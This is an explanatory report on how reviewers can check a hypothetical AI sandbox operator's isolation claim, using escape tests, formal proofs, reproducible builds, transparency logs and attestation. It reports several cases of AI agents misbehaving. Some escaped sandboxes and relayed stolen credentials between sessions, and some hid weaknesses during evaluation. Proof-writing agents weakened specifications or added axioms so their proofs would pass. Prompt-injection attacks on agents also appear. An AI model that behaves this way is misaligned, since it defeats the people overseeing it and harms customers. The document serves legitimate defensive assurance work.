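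Wiping a sandbox after every job does not guarantee that the next job starts fresh. OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on the shared package service, including commands, results and stolen credentials, so later agents could continue where earlier ones had stopped. After the company rebuilt the service, agents that had trained during the earlier period found a new way to pass messages. If the invented operator's package mirror accepts uploads, agents could use it the same way, and testers who reset the sandbox but not the mirror would have to treat all their attempts as connected.

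The result also depends on which model attacks, and newer models are not always better at escaping. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of attempts and the older GPT-5 in 50%. A tester therefore has to rerun the test with each new model instead of extrapolating from the last. Marchand and colleagues also found that success generally rose with the token budget, so a test that finds no escapes on a small budget does not rule out a weakness that a longer attack would find.

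More trials cannot expose an attacker that behaves normally until the evaluator approves the system and then starts causing harm. Singh (2026) analyses this case in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. During the test, the attacker behaves exactly as an untampered system would, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. In an experiment with AI agents doing banking tasks, an attack that began after approval caused about two extra security violations per four tasks. Postponing approval did not remove the problem, but continued monitoring with the power to withdraw approval reduced it.

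The same reasoning applies to an agent that finds a hole in its sandbox but doesn't use it while someone is watching. A tester can tell the agent to try as hard as it can to escape, but has no guarantee that it will try that hard.

### Why one escape outweighs many failures

The operator claims that code cannot get out. One reproducible escape refutes this claim, while failed attempts only put an upper limit on the estimated escape rate. The Trail of Bits test showed that its virtual machine is not a safe container for the model tested. The engineer could say only that Firecracker was a much harder target and that the model might have escaped with more time.

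An operator may argue that even a successful escape does not disprove the claim, because it violated one of the claim's assumptions. The fuller wording of the invented claim assumes that the host works correctly, so an escape through a bug in the host's kernel would leave the claim technically intact, even if a customer's files had changed. If the most likely attacks all violate the assumptions, the claim is too weak to be useful.

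The asymmetry depends on the claim that the software "cannot" escape. If the operator claimed only that escapes are rare, a single escape might not count against the claim. For example, one failure in 520 trials is better evidence for a failure rate of 0.5% than for a rate of 1%, because we would expect two or three failures at the lower rate and about five at the higher.

### Six assumptions between a test and a deployment claim

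Even a well-run test shows only what happened in the test. According to Singh and colleagues, its result can support a claim about real use only if the tester states six kinds of assumption, and even then it does not prove the claim. The same assumptions apply to tests of the sandbox itself.

| Assumption | What the tester states | What the invented service would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Which features of the real system the test reproduces | The same kernel, sandbox program, policy and mirror software |
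| Coverage | Which attacks and attacker positions the test includes | Attacks from installed packages and from code with administrator rights |
| Observability | Which events the test can detect | Detection of outside writes, address lookups and requests that the mirror passes on |
| Containment | What limits the harm if an attack succeeds | A second sandbox around the test copy |
| Transfer | Why the result should hold outside the test | Evidence that the operator's servers have the same setup |
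| Governance | Who can audit the test and how its result feeds into decisions | Open records and a named person who must act on a failure |

A claim is again only as well supported as the weakest assumption it needs, and missing information counts as no support. Singh and colleagues apply this rule to agents that do well in two popular test environments with simulated websites and tools. The evidence is strong in some respects, since testers can record every action and replay every task. But nothing in those environments has real consequences, so Singh and colleagues conclude that high scores don't support the claim that the agents are safe with people's real accounts.

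By this rule, a flawless test on a copy would not support the invented operator's claim about the service, no matter how many attempts the test included. The operator has offered no evidence that results from the copy transfer to the service.

The rule is deliberately harsh, and its result depends on which assumptions the reviewer treats as necessary. Singh and colleagues prefer to take those assumptions from an established standard, but acknowledge that none yet covers agents that use tools. They also graded their own examples. An operator and a reviewer could therefore disagree about the result, but they would at least have to say which assumption they disagree about.

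### Testing a copy and testing the live service

Anyone who can obtain the software can test a copy. The tester can crash it, change its settings and repeat the attack thousands of times without harming anyone else. Crashes are common enough to matter, and a crash on a live service could take down other customers' jobs.

When software runs on the user's own computer, testers can attack a copy that is close to what users run. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest that Rashidi describes, contestants attacked the commercial coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. An entry had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text did not count, nor did attacks that relied on the product's unsafe modes. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. The organisers set the rules and judged the entries, so the public did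 not have to rely on the makers for the result.

A hosted service may differ from any copy that outsiders can get. One of the products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied, e2b, is available both as the company's own cloud service and as software that customers host themselves. The researchers found that the default Firecracker release in the self-hosted version had not changed for 399 days, but they could only record the cloud service's version as "opaque". A customer who tests the self-hosted version therefore cannot learn whether the cloud service is more or less up to date.

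A test of the live service covers the real policy, the real mirror and whatever the operator's engineers have added. But it needs the operator's permission, which will probably exclude anything likely to disrupt other customers. An operator that knows which account belongs to the tester could also give that account a stricter sandbox. Singh compares his dormant attacker to the defeat devices that made cars meet emissions rules only during tests, and a dishonest operator could likewise tighten its sandbox only during tests. To make this harder, the tester can agree the rules of the test in advance and then work from ordinary customer accounts at times the operator doesn't know.

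The two kinds of test work best together. A reviewer can run the destructive attacks on a copy, then run a small set of harmless checks on both the copy and the live service. If the results differ, the copy is not faithful. If they match, this is some reassurance but not proof, since two versions can behave alike in 20 checks even when only one has the flaw that matters.

### Private red-teaming as evidence

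Operators can also attack their own systems, which security professionals call red-teaming. In the plan published after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI says it is building tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. The tests will cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual programs, and the company is working towards continuous attacks by AI agents.

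This could be a better test than any outsider can run, because OpenAI can attack the live environment, read all its source code and use models it has not released. The plan also covers the kind of supporting service through which its agents got out in July.

OpenAI's own testing is much weaker evidence for outsiders. The plan's passage on testing does not commit the company to publishing results. If OpenAI reported no escapes, a reader could not tell whether the boundary was strong, the attacker was weak, or a failure had gone undisclosed. Finding a problem also does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to a security evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it.

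An operator could make private tests more informative without revealing unpatched flaws by publishing the number of separate campaigns, the attacker and budget, the number of escapes, and the share of planted weaknesses that the tests caught. Such figures are rare. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about advanced AI models and found only one measure with exact counts of both failures and trials.

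Two further steps would guard against selective reporting. The operator could announce each test plan before the test, so that it could not quietly drop a bad run. It could also let an outsider secretly weaken one test environment, to check whether the tests detect the weakness. These steps would expose a careless operator, but a dishonest one could still invent its figures unless somebody independent watched the tests.

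For the invented claim, a repeatable test on a copy could show that the boundary fails, or that a named attacker with a known budget did not get through it. If the tester made 200 independent attempts without an escape, that attacker could still plausibly escape in up to about 1.5% of attempts. The test would not show what a stronger attacker could do, or whether the operator's servers run the same boundary as the copy.

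## Proving properties of the boundary by machine

A machine-checked proof covers every input and every sequence of events that a mathematical model of the software allows, including attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers only the attacks that someone tried. The person writing the proof states the property the software should have and argues for it in small logical steps. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

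A reviewer can rerun the proof checker, so they don't need to trust the author or follow the argument. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves properties of xv6, a small teaching operating system. The published proof has about 1.6 million lines, most of them written by AI agents, and takes 81 minutes to recheck on a 24-core virtual machine.

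### What a reviewer still has to read

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem is the one a customer needs. The reviewer therefore has to read the specification, the exact statement of what the software should do. The main xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of the project's own definitions and about 21,000 lines describing the processor, which is a lot to read but far less than the whole proof.

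A specification can be true because of an assumption that makes it useless. At one stage, the xv6 theorem about surviving crashes assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. The checker could accept a proof of this theorem, but the theorem showed nothing about whether files survive a crash.

The reviewer also has to read the assumptions. Rocq, the proof system that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, can list every axiom a theorem relies on, but not the ways a real computer differs from the model.

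The checker itself could have a bug, but this is the smallest worry, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* advises readers who doubt a proof to examine its assumptions instead. A second checker reduces the risk further, and an AI agent has since translated the whole xv6 proof into Lean, a different proof system.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-established example is seL4. It is a microkernel, a kernel that keeps only the most basic functions and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Programs on seL4 can act only through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each give access to one object. seL4's developers finished their first proof in 2009, and the verified code now has about 10,000 lines.

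That first proof established functional correctness, meaning the C source code does what the specification describes and nothing else. Later proofs added integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (a program cannot learn information without authorisation). The invented operator's rule on writing is an integrity property. Its claim has no rule on reading, which would be a confidentiality property.

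These properties don't hold on every machine. The table combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* with two later or broader sources. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the processors where a further proof connects the C code to the compiled program.

| Processor | Proved for the C code | Proof reaches the compiled program | Includes virtual machine support |
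|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Yes | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Not listed | Yes |
| 64-bit Intel and AMD | Correctness only | Not listed | No |

If the hypothetical operator uses ordinary Intel servers, it could cite only the last row, and only if it runs the kernel on a single core, because the multicore version is unverified. The claim "Our sandbox runs on seL4" is therefore incomplete unless the operator names the processor and settings.

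The proofs also leave out about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches. They assume the hardware works and that devices with direct access to memory do not misbehave. The confidentiality proof excludes timing channels, through which a program can work out a secret from how long operations take. One customer's code could steal another's password this way without contradicting the theorem.

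The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. Although this is the developers' own record, it suggests that reviewers' time is best spent on what the proof leaves out.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says the kernel's design, code and original proof took about 25 person-years in total, and thinks a second attempt would take fewer than ten. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), the confidentiality work alone took about 51 person-months. The project's blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost at less than $400 per line of code, excluding one-off spending on tools. Trustworthy Systems compares this with a rule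 of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-level Common Criteria certificate, which it considers weaker assurance.

### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

A kernel proof covers what programs can access, but the kernel has no representation of an AI agent or its tools. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) addresses the agent framework, one level above the kernel, which is the ordinary software that receives a model's requests and carries them out.

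The proof makes no assumptions about the AI's training, intentions or ability. It represents the AI as a procedure with no body, so the verifier has to allow for any action the procedure might return. A more capable model therefore gains no advantage at this boundary.

The framework accepts only a fixed list of action types, each with its own arguments. Moon and Varshney call this list the typed action space. They verified PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with four action types. The boundary policy lets the agent read files only under its workspace folder, call only allowlisted tools, and take only a limited number of steps.

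Formally, the policy is a condition *Π*(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*), where *s* is the framework's state before a step, *a* is the action the AI requests, *e* is what the framework does, and *s′* is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses a request, *e* is an event with no outside effect.

The theorem needs two results:

1. A simplified model of the framework satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions.
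2. The detailed model of the framework starts in a matching state, and each of its steps matches a step of the simplified model with the same action. Whenever the simplified step satisfies its policy, the detailed step satisfies *Π*.

These results are enough because the second lets us match any sequence of actions with a run of the simplified model, built one step at a time. The first guarantees that every step of that run is safe, and the second carries this safety back to the detailed model. Moon and Varshney checked the argument with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The check took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the example programs.

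The theorem applies to a deployed agent only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity, and they assume it rather than prove it. If the agent can also open a network connection directly from Python, or exploit a bug in the kernel, the theorem does not cover the result. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox.

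The guarantee is also weaker when the listed actions are broader. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the framework can decide whether to run the command but cannot control what the command then does. This is a serious limitation for the invented service, whose agents exist to write and run code. The operator would need a proof about the sandbox or kernel underneath, and a proof about the framework could only supplement it.

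### One property that fits and one that does not

Suppose the invented operator gives its agent an action `Read(path)` and wants to prove that the agent can read only inside `/work`. The framework reads the file if the path begins with `/work` and refuses otherwise.

The proof has two cases. If the path begins with `/work`, the read satisfies the policy. If it doesn't, nothing is read, so the policy still holds. The same reasoning applies to every request, so no sequence of requests, however long, can violate the policy.

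`/workshop/plan.txt` also begins with `/work`. So does `/work/../secrets/key`, where `..` means "go up one folder". The proof is correct, but the agent can still read the secret key. The PocketFlow theorem expresses its own folder rule with a function called `StartsWith`. If this is a plain text comparison, as the name suggests, the theorem has the same weakness unless other code cleans up the paths first. A better specification would work out which file the path leads to, including through links, and the proof would then need a model of the file system.

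Suppose the operator wants to prove that the agent never misleads a customer about what its code does. The framework can detect that the agent sent a message, but whether the message is misleading depends on its meaning. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason. The operator could instead prove a narrower property, for example that each report's list of changed files matches the files the agent wrote.

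Permitted actions can be harmful too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes running AI agents on seL4 and giving each one only the functions its task needed. On a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the agent's data, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls to functions that the agents did not hold. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used a permitted payment function to send money to the attacker. A rule about recipients could stop many of these, but a capability for the function does not include such a rule.

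Alhindi's system also produces a complete list of every agent's capabilities before it starts, so a reviewer can analyse them as a whole. In a team of five accounting agents, no single agent combined untrusted input, private data and the power to act, but the team did, because the agents passed text to one another. In 7 of 40 trial runs, a malicious email led the team to change a supplier's bank details, and the kernel would have permitted every step.

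### Proofs about a cloud service and a whole kernel

Amazon has a proof of this kind for its Nitro Isolation Engine, which is used in a commercial service. The engine is a small component of the company's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says the integrity theorem shows that operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private state. The confidentiality theorem shows that information can leave a virtual machine only through permitted flows.

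Amazon has formally verified part of its Nitro hypervisor. In a 2026 conference abstract, Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. These cover the core operations for managing virtual machines, but not yet the management of attached devices or the virtual interrupt controller. The proofs also assume that the compiler and hardware work correctly. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", which is broader than what Amazon has proved.

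Amazon has published its verification tools, and Saidi says the company plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Until then, reviewers cannot rerun the checker on the engine and must trust Amazon's report of the result, as they would with a private red-team test.

The xv6 proof is more open and closer to the invented claim. It includes a sandbox that blocks several system calls, and the theorem states that no program a user runs inside it can change any file, except through files its parent had already opened for it. The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the compiler. It also covers several processor cores working at once, which the seL4 proofs do not.

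The xv6 theorem does not rule out data leaks between programs. Its model of the computer has a disk and serial ports but no network card, so it has no counterpart to the invented claim's rule about contacting only the mirror.

*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) also applies these methods to confidential virtual machines, presenting machine-checked proofs of confidentiality and integrity for AMD's version. Such proofs are about a model of the platform, so they cannot show that a particular chip matches that model.

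### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He noted that verification was laborious, typically needed PhD-level training, and was still mostly confined to research projects.

The xv6 project is strong evidence that formal proof now takes less work. It took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus rented computers and the time of two researchers. Even if both worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 25 person-years for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's contribution, because the seL4 team had to invent many of its methods and the xv6 researchers are experts who designed the main abstractions themselves. They also typed about 160,000 words of instructions to the agents. An operator without such experts might not get the same result.

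AI also makes proofs easier to maintain, which matters for a service that changes every week. The xv6 proof was updated 26 times for new versions of the kernel's code. Among the 25 updates that could be measured, the median took 35 minutes of agent time.

When agents write the proofs, reviewers have a new reason to read the specification carefully. Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed a function's specification to make its proof easier. One agent altered the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past a bug it had not recognised. A reviewer could catch the axiom by listing the theorem's assumptions, but a weakened specification may not show up in that list.

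Moon and Varshney had AI models write their specifications as well as their proofs. To stop the AI from restating what the code already did, they had it write the safety property without seeing the code. When they removed this restriction in an experiment, the AI found that one program did not fit their template and left the list of tool calls empty. The rule that every tool call must be on the allowlist was then true because there were no tool calls to check. The specification still passed all three of their automated quality checks.

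One proposed further check is that each safety rule has something to apply to. This resembles the way testers plant weaknesses as controls. A reviewer can similarly ask for a deliberately unsafe version of the software for which the theorem does not hold.

### From the proved model to the running service

A model can differ from the computer it describes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests comparing their model with an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but in one, the model's disk always handled requests in order while the emulator's did not. They corrected the model and the affected proofs. They also found an error in the standard RISC-V processor model they had built on. Such tests make a model more credible, but they cannot rule out further discrepancies.

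The verified component is also only part of the service. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, and that building on a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. Alhindi's prototype ran on emulated hardware in a configuration that the seL4 proofs do not cover. At the invented service, the proxy and the package mirror would need their own proofs, because a proof about the kernel alone would not have covered the route that OpenAI's agents took.

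A proof applies to one version of the software. A reproducible build can help show that a released program was built from the proved source code, and attestation can help show that a particular machine is running that program.

For the invented claim, a published proof could establish that, within its model, no code in a sandbox can change files outside its work folder or contact anything except the mirror. It would not establish whether the hardware and the mirror behave as the proof assumes, or whether the operator's servers run the version that the proof covers.

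## Matching the reviewed source code to the program that was released

Code reviews and most machine-checked proofs apply to source code, but computers run compiled programs. An attacker who controls the compiler, the build server or the download site can add code that a reviewer of the source will never see. Lamb (2026) points out that anyone may inspect open-source software for malicious flaws, but almost all software reaches users already compiled. If the invented operator publishes both the source code and a compiled version of its sandbox program, a reviewer who studies the source learns nothing about the compiled version until something links the two.

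### How a reproducible build works

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical program. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gives this definition and describes how volunteers apply it to Debian, a large Linux distribution. The check has three steps:

1. The developer fixes the inputs: the exact source code, compiler, libraries, settings and commands. Debian's build servers record the build environment of each package in a small file.
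2. Someone independent recreates that environment on their own machine and builds the program again.
3. The rebuilder compares the hash of the result with the hash of the file that users download.

If the hashes match, the released program is exactly what that source code produces in that environment. The reviewer doesn't have to trust the developer's build server, because any code the server added would change the hash. But they do have to trust the rebuilder, unless they rebuild the program themselves. Levsen, who works on Debian's rebuilding service, asks, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" and calls on other people to run their own.

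The compiler is one of the fixed inputs, so a malicious compiler would insert the same backdoor into every honest rebuild. One remedy is to build the compiler from something people can inspect. The February report from Reproducible Builds (2026), which coordinates this work, mentions pnut, a C compiler that can build itself from human-readable source code using only a standard command shell.

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. A program can differ between builds because it stores the time it was compiled or the name of the folder it was built in. Levsen's list of causes begins with timestamps, followed by folder names. *No Snake Oil* (2026), a paper on Python packages, cites earlier research that found timestamps inside the package archives were the main cause for those packages. Developers can often fix timestamp mismatches by giving the build tools a fixed date instead of the current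 time.

A mismatch between the released program and one built from the reviewed source is weak evidence of tampering, but a reviewer can't ignore it, because a backdoor would also cause one. The tool diffoscope shows where the two files differ. The reviewer can explain the mismatch if only a date differs, but the operator needs to explain any difference in the program's instructions.

The rebuilder also has to compare the right file. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in October that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for Signal, a messaging app. A developer's own copy may match the source code even when the copy from an app store does not.

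### How much software passes the check

According to Levsen's figures from May 2026, rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for standard Intel and AMD processors in Debian's next release, forky, and 98.3% of the packages that are the same for every processor. For the current release, trixie, they could reproduce 95.6% of the Intel and AMD packages. The rate was only 82.7% for trixie's security updates, which a sandbox operator ought to install fastest, although just 15 source packages accounted for the failures.

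These figures come from rebuilding the files that Debian distributes, under conditions as close as possible to the original build. Debian also has a stress test, which varies the conditions to expose hidden causes of mismatch. Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, argues that rebuilding the distributed files is the test that matters to users, because it covers the programs they run. In May 2026 he announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". The release software now keeps new packages out of the next release if rebuilders can't reproduce them, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

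NixOS, another Linux distribution, uses a package collection called nixpkgs. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from versions of that collection from 2017 to 2023. Between 69% and 91% were identical, and the rate rose over time. Embedded build dates caused about 15% of the failures.

Container images, which matter more for sandboxes, are reproducible much less often. Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a container image. Only 56% produced an image. Of those images, just 2.7% were reproducible without changes to the build setup, and 78.7% were still not reproducible after such changes. An operator that publishes an ordinary Dockerfile has therefore probably not given reviewers a way to check its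 image.

Even a high percentage of reproducible packages can leave a gap in the trusted computing base. On an example system in Levsen's talk, 60 of the 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. At that rate, a sandbox image with 300 packages would contain about eight that are not reproducible. An unreproducible kernel matters much more than an unreproducible font, so a reviewer should ask for the list of these packages instead of the percentage.

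### Two attacks, one of which a rebuild would miss

In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) showed that the larger part of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download and build.

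A reproducible build from the release archive would not have exposed this attack. The rebuilder would have run the same hidden script and got the same backdoored library, with a matching hash. The script also checked whether it was running as part of a Debian or Red Hat-style package build, so someone who compiled the archive by hand would have got a clean library. Freund thought this was probably meant to hinder investigators.

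Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. That month, a participant on Debian's developer mailing list argued that an automatic comparison might have spared Debian the problem. But Josefsson (2025) explains in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* that release archives usually contain many generated or copied files that are not in the repository. The malicious script would therefore have been one difference among many. Josefsson suggests that projects publish a recipe for deriving the archive from the repository, which others can then verify. Debian now has a service, debaudit, that compares its source packages with the original projects' releases or with source repositories. Comparing Debian's package with the xz project's release would not have revealed the script, because the release also contained it.

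In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They interfered with the build and left the official source code unchanged. According to SLSA (2026), a framework for securing how software is built, an independent party rebuilding from the clean source would have got a different result from the published files if the builds had been reproducible.

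A rebuild can catch code added between the source and the release, but not code already in the source. A reviewer should also check that everyone means the same thing by "the source". If an auditor reads the invented operator's repository while the rebuilder starts from a release archive, both can do their jobs properly and still miss an attack like the one on xz.

### Signed provenance and trust in the build service

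Build provenance is a signed record of which service built a file, from which source code and with which settings. A reviewer checks the signature, then confirms that the hash in the record matches the file and that the record names the expected source and build service. Checking the record takes much less work than rebuilding the program, but the reviewer has to trust that the build service recorded the build accurately.

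Three projects supply most of the tools and standards for recording how a program was built. In-toto defines a common format for the records. Sigstore provides signing and a public log of signatures. SLSA defines levels of assurance, and SLSA's *Build* describes the problems each level addresses. Level 1 requires a record to exist, which helps against mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted service to generate and sign the record, which helps against tampering after the build. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and from its signing keys, which helps against tampering during the build.

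The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance records. The attackers proposed a code change that ran inside the project's automated build system and planted malicious files in a shared store of downloaded packages. The next official release build loaded those files, which read a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish packages with genuine signatures. The records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, because the attack took place inside that process.

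According to SLSA, the build system met level 2 but not level 3, whose isolation rules would have blocked the shared store as a route. That seems right, but level 3 has limits too. In June 2026, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and added malicious code to several repositories without review. The company's build system turned this code into at least 32 compromised packages with valid provenance, according to Unit 42, a security research group. Better isolation would not have helped, because the system correctly built what was in the repository. A rebuild from the same version of the code would presumably have matched the released packages.

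A careful reviewer could still have caught the Red Hat attack by comparing the version named in the provenance with the version that people had reviewed. If the invented operator runs its own build service, the signed provenance is just another statement by the operator. If an outside company runs the service, a dishonest operator would have to deceive or recruit that company to falsify the provenance.

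### The arithmetic of a transparency log

An operator could publish a reproducible program and send one customer a different one. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list, makes this harder to hide. The operator adds the hash of each release to the log, and customers' software refuses any release without proof that its hash is in the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* shows how to add a transparency log to a small service in under 500 lines of code.

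The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that combines many hashes into one. Suppose it has four entries with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, and let *H*(*a*, *b*) be the hash of *a* and *b* together. The log's operator computes:

*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂)

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*R*₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

The last value, *R*₄, is the root, and changing any entry would change it. The operator signs the root together with the size of the log. This signed snapshot is called a checkpoint.

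An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the third entry is there, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The customer computes *h*₃ from the release they received, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and checks that the result equals *R*₄.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so proving that a release is among a million entries takes about 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. For a billion entries, the proof needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

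A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose the log grows from four entries to eight. The new root is *R*₈ = *H*(*R*₄, *h*₅₆₇₈), where *h*₅₆₇₈ combines the four new entries. A reviewer who saved *R*₄ needs only *h*₅₆₇₈ to check the new root. If the operator had altered the second entry, the left half of the tree would no longer produce *R*₄ and the check would fail. Other log sizes can require a few more hashes, but the proof remains small.

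### Keeping the log the same for everyone

Neither proof prevents a split view, in which an operator keeps two logs and shows them to different people. The operator could show a customer a log that includes a malicious release, and show everyone else a log that doesn't. Each log would be consistent with itself, so every proof would pass.

Independent witnesses guard against a log presenting conflicting versions to different customers. A witness stores the last checkpoint it received from a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof. Customers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Valsorda's service requires two out of three, so two conflicting versions could both be accepted only if at least one witness signed both, which an honest witness will not do.

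If customers accept a weaker rule, such as any three signatures out of ten, the operator could get three witnesses to sign one version of the log and the other seven to sign another. Valsorda therefore advises that people who monitor such a log should regularly see signatures from at least eight of the ten. Because 3 + 8 is greater than 10, the two groups must share at least one witness. If they share only one, that witness has to be honest.

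The number of witnesses can also be misleading. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices with custodians around the world, but a single team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network. According to the page, more independent operators would make the network stronger. In spring 2026, Transparency.dev still described TrustFabric's newer production witness as in preparation. According to *Rekor v2*, Sigstore has built witnessing into the new version of its signature log.

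Witnesses do not read the entries, so they would sign a checkpoint that included a malicious release. Someone else has to monitor the contents. Google's log for the Go programming language shows how this can work at scale. It records the hash of every library version that Google's download service has handled, and the standard Go tool checks an inclusion proof for each library it downloads. If a library's author finds a version in the log that they never published, they know that something is wrong.

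An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest. The invented operator could give a customer last year's release, with a vulnerability it has since fixed, and the proof would still be valid. Customers' software should therefore also check the version number.

### What a reviewer can do without the source code

Many operators keep their source code private. They can still publish compiled programs, hashes or both, and each lets a reviewer check something different.

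| What the operator publishes | What a reviewer can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Only a hash | Whether a file that turns up later, for example in an audit, is the same one | What the program does |
| The compiled program | How it behaves in tests, what changed between versions, and whether its open-source parts match public releases | Whether it came from the source code that an auditor read |
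| The program, with each release in a witnessed log | Also whether other customers were offered the same releases | The same |
| An auditor's hash from their own rebuild | Whether the release matches the source code that the auditor built | Whether the auditor read that code carefully |

Examining a compiled program can expose a backdoor. Freund became suspicious of xz because failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He then traced the processor's steps to see where the program's behaviour changed when the backdoor was active, although he described himself as neither a security researcher nor a reverse engineer. This was difficult because the backdoor ran only under certain conditions and seemed to detect some debugging tools. Finding nothing strange in a compiled sandbox program is therefore weak evidence, as are failed escape attempts.

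Having an auditor rebuild the program gives outsiders the most assurance relative to how much the operator discloses. The auditor reads the private source code, builds it on a machine the operator doesn't control and publishes the hash of the result. Outsiders can then compare it with the hash of the released program without seeing the code. This only works if the build is reproducible, so operators with closed source code have as much reason as others to remove timestamps, which can change the hash from one build to the next.

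A newer technique might avoid the rebuild. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus run the compiler inside a virtual machine that outputs the program along with a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler produced it from particular source code. In principle, an auditor could publish a hash of the source code they had read, and the operator could prove that the release was compiled from that code.

All of this requires a released program to examine. The invented operator runs its sandboxes on its own servers, so its customers never need to download the sandbox program, and the operator can choose whether to publish it. Apple has chosen to publish the software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests.

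For the invented claim, a reproducible build could show that the published sandbox program was built from the source code that reviewers read, tested or proved things about. A witnessed log could show that the operator has not secretly published a different program for some customers. Neither would show that the operator's servers are running any published version.

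## Checking by remote attestation what a distant machine is running

Customers cannot inspect the operator's servers, but they can use remote attestation to check which program is running. The machine computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. Hardware made by someone other than the operator signs the measurement. The customer then compares it with the measurement that the reviewed software should produce.

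The signature usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine, such as a confidential virtual machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's version treats the hypervisor as an adversary. This suits a reviewer who doubts the operator, because the operator normally controls the hypervisor.

### Who produces the evidence and who judges it

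The usual vocabulary comes from RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures), an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks the evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to send confidential code to the machine.

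The verifier needs an endorsement and a reference value from other sources. An endorsement is a statement, typically a certificate from the manufacturer, that the hardware can measure and sign reliably. A reference value is the measurement the verifier expects.

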